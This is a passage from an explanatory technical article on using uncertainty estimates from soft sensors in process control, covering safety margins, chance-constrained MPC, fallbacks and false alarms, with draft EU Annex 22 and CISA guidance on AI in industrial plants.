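| 0.1% | 1.35% | 0.14% | 22% |

The column's impurity never falls below 0.5%, so with a standard deviation of 0.44, no load would keep the violation rate to 1%. The plant would have to get a better estimate or stop.

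The last column of the table shows the effect of false confidence. If the true standard deviation is 0.2 points, a back-off of 0.08 points is only 0.41 standard deviations, and the limit is exceeded about a third of the time. Setting a stricter target rate hardly helps, because the back-off is still a multiple of the understated standard deviation.

The formula also assumes that errors average zero. The column's straight-line model underestimates impurity at high loads, so a controller with a target of 1.42% would raise the load to 1.085, where the true impurity is 1.68%. That is better than the 1.86% it reached without back-off, but still off-specification. Keeping the true impurity at the limit would require a back-off of 0.17 points, which the engineers could learn only from laboratory results at loads near 1.

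A plant can instead set the margin from the violations it observes. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) does this for simulated antibody production. A filter after the existing controller changes a planned move as little as possible when it predicts a violation. A second routine adjusts the margin according to what past violations cost. The cost of violations was more than 60% lower than in the same plant without the filter. This learning would be slow on the column, because the plant would see about one violation a week with three laboratory results a day and a 5% violation rate.

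A safety margin reduces production more when the process spends more of its time at the limit. *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (2026) describes a controller that forecasts temperatures with a learned model and must keep them below 800 K. On one path the temperature peaked at 805.8 K. Lowering the limit inside the controller by 13 K reduced the peak to 796.3 K and changed the average laser power by less than 0.5%, because the temperature oscillates and only the tops of the oscillations had reached the limit. On another path the peak with the margin was 799.5 K, so the margin was only just big enough. The column runs at its limit all day, so the whole margin would reduce its load.

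### Chance-constrained and cautious control

Model predictive control (MPC) can work out a separate back-off for every move it considers. A chance constraint is a limit that the process must respect with a stated probability. If the forecast for step $j$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and the limit is $b$, then

$$P(y_j \le b) \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mu_j \le b - z_{1-\varepsilon}\,\sigma_j.$$

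The controller can therefore run close to the limit in familiar conditions and must stay further away in unfamiliar ones.

Cautious MPC puts the uncertainty into the objective as well. If the aim is to stay near a target, the expected squared miss is

$$E\big[(y_j - y_{\text{target}})^2\big] = (\mu_j - y_{\text{target}})^2 + \sigma_j^2.$$

Suppose the target for the column is 1.2%. One load has a forecast of 1.20% with a standard deviation of 0.44, which gives an expected squared deviation from the target of 0.19. Another has a forecast of 1.30% with a standard deviation of 0.05, which gives 0.0125. The controller chooses the second load because its expected squared deviation is smaller, although its average forecast is further from the target.

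Tan, Mitsos and Cramer (2026), in *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, tested both ideas on a simulated polymerization reactor. The reactor had to stay within 2 °C of 90 °C, and the temperature it would reach if all cooling failed had to stay below 109 °C. The researchers first trained the Gaussian processes on data from a single two-hour batch under a conventional controller, then refitted them after every batch. Each experiment had 20 runs with different measurement noise.

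When the aim was to hold 90 °C, chance constraints made no visible difference because the target was in the middle of the permitted band and the $\sigma^2$ term already steered the controller away from uncertain moves. When the aim was to make as much polymer as possible, the objective contained only the average forecast, and the constraints mattered a great deal. A controller that applied the limits only to the average forecast broke both severely in the first batch, and large violations continued in later batches even though the model had data from earlier ones. With 95% chance constraints, none of the 20 runs broke a limit in the first batch.

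The cautious controller made much less polymer at first because it stayed where the starting data were densest. Each batch added data near the edge of the familiar region, which let the controller move further out. By about the seventh batch, both versions came close to the output of a controller with a perfect model. The column's engineers could copy this by raising the load in small steps and waiting for a laboratory result at each one.

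Twenty runs without a violation do not rule out violations in up to 14% of batches. Tan and colleagues also assumed that instruments measure every state of the reactor every 50 seconds, but in a soft-sensor loop the next true value may take hours to arrive.

Chance constraints can also leave the controller with no permitted move. In a band of ±2 °C, with 95% confidence required on each side, no temperature satisfies both limits once the standard deviation exceeds 1.2 °C. Tan and colleagues made some constraints soft, so that the controller may break them at a heavy penalty. This keeps the controller running, but those constraints are no longer guaranteed to hold with the stated confidence.

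Forecasts several steps ahead cause another difficulty. If every step adds an independent error of 0.05 points to a starting error of the same size, the standard deviation after 12 steps is 0.18 and the column's target falls to 1.20%. That is too strict, because the real controller gets new readings at every step and corrects its course. Bradford, Imsland and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes*, avoid the problem by calculating the back-offs in advance:

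1. Fit a Gaussian process to plant data.
2. Draw many random functions from it, each one a possible version of the plant.
3. Simulate the controller on every version, corrections included, with trial back-offs.
4. Adjust the back-offs until a large enough share of the runs stays within the limits from start to finish.

During operation the controller needs only the average forecast and the stored back-offs, so it runs fast. The condition in step 4 is a joint chance constraint, which covers the whole run and is much stricter than a 5% allowance at each step. Under the per-step allowance, a process that sat at its tightened limit throughout a two-hour batch, with a step every 50 seconds, would exceed the real limit in about seven of the 144 steps.

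All the simulated plants come from the same Gaussian process. If its length scale is too long, they resemble one another too closely and the back-offs are too small. The optimiser's curse makes this worse, because the controller tends to choose moves whose uncertainty the model understates.

### Slowing the controller

A controller can also respond more weakly to an estimate that it should trust less. A common rule moves the controller's working value only part of the way towards each new estimate, by the fraction

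$$w = \frac{\sigma_{\text{process}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{process}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{estimate}}^2},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{process}}$ is the typical change in quality since the last value. If that is 0.1 points, the controller follows 80% of a change in an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.05, but only 5% of one with a standard deviation of 0.44.

This works well against random noise, but it only delays the effect of a lasting error. Suppose the column's controller acts once an hour, starting from a load of 1, and the next laboratory result arrives after eight hours. If the controller closes half of the remaining gap each time, the true impurity is 1.86% by then. If it closes a tenth, the impurity is only 1.70%, though it would eventually reach 1.86% too. The slower controller also corrects real disturbances more slowly. If a heavier feed added 0.2 percentage points of impurity, 0.09 would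 remain eight hours later.

### Asking for a laboratory sample

Of these responses, only an extra sample produces new information about quality. If the soft sensor's standard deviation is 0.44 and the laboratory's is 0.05, the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05. The column's target then returns from 0.78% to 1.42%, and the load from 0.53 to 0.96, for as long as conditions stay the same. Samples from unusual conditions also supply data that the training records lack.

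A soft sensor that gives an estimate every minute and flags 1% of them as uncertain would request about 14 laboratory samples a day, when the routine is three. The software should therefore request one sample per period of high uncertainty and then wait. Engineers should label these samples as sensor-requested, because mixing them with routine results would overrepresent difficult cases in a check of overall coverage.

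### Holding the last good value

When the software rejects an estimate, the loop can keep using the last one it accepted. This suits a brief sensor fault, where the process is fine and only the reading is wrong. It is the wrong response to a real upset, such as a failure of the column's heater.

When the plant holds the last good estimate, it also has to hold the valve. Many controllers keep adjusting while there is a gap between the estimate and the target, and the gap stays the same while the estimate is held. If the last good value was 1.45% and the target is 1.5%, the column's controller, which corrects half the gap in each cycle, would add 0.025 to the load every cycle, or 0.25 over ten cycles.

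A hold also needs a time limit. If disturbances can raise the column's impurity by at most 0.02 percentage points an hour, a hold that starts at a true impurity of 1.42% is safe for four hours.

### Switching to a fallback

The column's fallback could be a fixed load of 0.8, which gives 1.14% impurity and is well within the recorded range. Other plants could return to controlling a temperature, hand the loop to an operator, or use a physical model. Lawrence and colleagues note that first-principles models may extrapolate beyond the conditions of their data, and that some hybrid soft sensors add a learned correction to such a model. In unfamiliar conditions, a plant with such a sensor could drop the correction and use the physical model alone.

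The fallback must not use the estimate or the transmitter that caused the doubt, for the same reason that protection layers must fail independently. Entering and leaving fallback also need separate thresholds. The column might enter fallback when the standard deviation passes 0.2 and leave only when it has stayed below 0.1 for an hour and a laboratory result agrees with the estimate. With a single threshold, the plant would switch back and forth whenever the uncertainty fluctuated around that value.

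Some soft sensors, like the weighted conformal method in the engineering benchmark, give no estimate when the inputs are unfamiliar. An operator can deal with a blank display, but engineers have to specify what a control loop should do in that case before the loop goes into service.

### False warnings and misplaced trust

Suppose 1% of the column's estimates are badly wrong, and the warning catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of the good estimates. At one estimate a minute, operators would get about 42 flags a day, 13 of them correct. If every false flag moved the column into a fallback that lasts until the next laboratory result, the column would almost always be in fallback. Strong responses therefore need stricter triggers than mild ones. The controller can widen its margin continuously as the stated uncertainty grows, but it should switch to a fallback only when the uncertainty is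 large and persistent.

Nine national cyber and security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued joint guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that false alarms can cause needless downtime, distract operators and lead to further mistakes. It advises plants to compare the number of false alarms with how often real problems occur, as in the calculation above.

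The opposite danger is that operators stop checking the estimates. According to CISA, people who rely heavily on AI can overlook problems that it misses and lose the skill to run equipment by hand. A plant that falls back on manual control would then have no one who could run it well.

Even careful reviewers can miss errors. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug maker whose AI tool proposed risk levels for manufacturing incidents. Each proposal looked reasonable, and quality staff approved them all. A review of several months of results showed that one site had never received a "high" rating. The tool had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but that site did packaging. Soft sensor errors can be missed in the same way, since each estimate in a biased series can look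 plausible. Operators therefore need a running comparison with laboratory results, such as a CUSUM chart, as well as the latest value and its interval.

Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that general training in AI risk is not enough and that companies should test whether reviewers catch specific, known failures under realistic time pressure. For the column, a trainer could replay the run at a load of 1.15 and see whether the operator questions the reading of 1.48%. Drapeau adds that a test result applies only to that person, that version of the system and that task, so a retrained soft sensor would need a new test.

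### What the draft EU rules for medicines ask

In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international body of medicines inspectorates, published a draft of *Annex 22*, which would add guidance on AI to the rules for good manufacturing practice (GMP). The draft covers trained models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would probably cover a soft sensor that steers a real penicillin fermentation, but it would not cover one in a refinery, because GMP applies to medicines.

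Under the draft, the system should, where applicable, log the model's confidence score for every prediction during testing. The model should have a threshold so that it predicts only when suitable, and the company should consider having it return "undecided" when confidence is very low. In operation, the company should monitor whether inputs remain within the model's intended range, as the American rules for emissions soft sensors also require.

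The draft also calls for test data that cover rare variations, with enough cases in every subgroup for adequate statistical confidence. Such data would expose a soft sensor whose intervals fail only at high loads, but they are hard to obtain for a plant with few extreme samples.

The draft excludes models that might give different outputs for identical inputs, and says companies should not use them in critical applications. It calls these models probabilistic, which is confusing because a model can output a probability distribution and still give the same one each time it gets the same input. The draft also excludes models that keep learning during use.

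| Method | Same inputs, same output? | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with fixed records and settings | Yes | Covered |
| Fixed ensemble, or network with a noise output | Yes | Covered |
| Split conformal with a fixed calibration set | Yes | Covered |
| Monte Carlo dropout with new random draws each time | No | Excluded |
| Bayesian network that draws new weights each time | No | Excluded |
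| Repeated language-model runs | Not reliably | Excluded, and the draft also excludes language models by name |
| Adaptive conformal, or a model that refits itself after each batch | Only until the next update | Apparently excluded as continuously learning |

Repeated random sampling is excluded because an inspector might not be able to reproduce the plant's decisions. With ten random runs, the measured spread is typically off by about a quarter. If the plant returns "undecided" whenever the spread exceeds 0.10 points, a case whose true spread is about 0.10 could be "undecided" on one attempt and accepted on the next.

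Engineers can often keep the method and still avoid the exclusion. A Bayesian network becomes a fixed ensemble if they draw 64 sets of weights once, store them and use the same 64 for every estimate. Storing a set of dropout patterns works the same way. This does not work for the language-model method of Tong and colleagues, because the draft excludes the model itself.

A soft sensor that always gives the same output for the same input can still have an incorrect confidence score. The column's straight line, with its constant ±0.14 margin, is repeatable in this way, but it would never return "undecided", even at a load of 1.15.

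The draft also lets a company test a model less if a person makes the final decision. The company must then describe the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's performance as it would any manual process, and keep records. Depending on the risk, a person may have to review every output. A person can do this for batch release, but a soft sensor that updates every minute produces 1,440 outputs a day.

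The exclusion may be revised or dropped. In an interview with Cell & Gene (2026), Brendan Cuddy of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) said the drafting group would decide whether to judge models by their impact on the product rather than by whether they are deterministic or probabilistic. EMA then held an expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The agenda on EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page covered how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, what should happen when safeguards fail or detect uncertainty, and whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of safeguards and oversight is enough.

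The workshop did not settle the matter. According to GMP Compliance's *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, EMA's inspectors plan to give the Commission a final text by the end of 2026. Pharmaceutical Online reported on 4 November 2026 that the annex was still a consultation draft and had received about 1,300 comments.

### What the cyber agencies advise

The CISA guidance, published on 3 December 2025, is voluntary and applies to critical infrastructure such as power, water and chemical plants. It focuses on machine learning and language models but says operators may also use it for traditional statistical models, which would include a linear soft sensor.

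CISA lists drift among the risks of AI in plants. It recommends logging the inputs and outputs of AI components, setting bounds for safe behaviour and training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors. For the column, staff could compare the estimate with a temperature that the model does not use.

CISA's failsafe guidance advises plants to keep conventional automation or manual control available and to set thresholds for switching back to it from AI. It also advises them to cover AI failure in their existing safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI system. CISA leaves the threshold values to each plant, so engineers still have to work out how much stated uncertainty should trigger the switch and whether those uncertainty estimates are reliable.

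CISA also advises plants to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Read strictly, this advice would rule out many closed-loop soft sensors, although plants have run linear ones for decades. Requiring an operator to approve every move would add little protection unless the operator has evidence independent of the soft sensor and enough time to act on it.

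The guidance is firmest about language models. It says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings because they can produce plausible but false information. Language models have become much more capable since the guidance was published, but accuracy alone does not remove its separate concern that auditors may be unable to trace how an AI system reached a decision.

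This affects the two language-model methods for correcting soft sensors differently. Engineers can inspect MCC's choice of reference sensors before the plant relies on it. ROAM consults its language model during operation, so a wrong judgement could alter the estimates before anyone reviews it. Under either set of rules, ROAM would be much harder to justify in a loop that affects safety.
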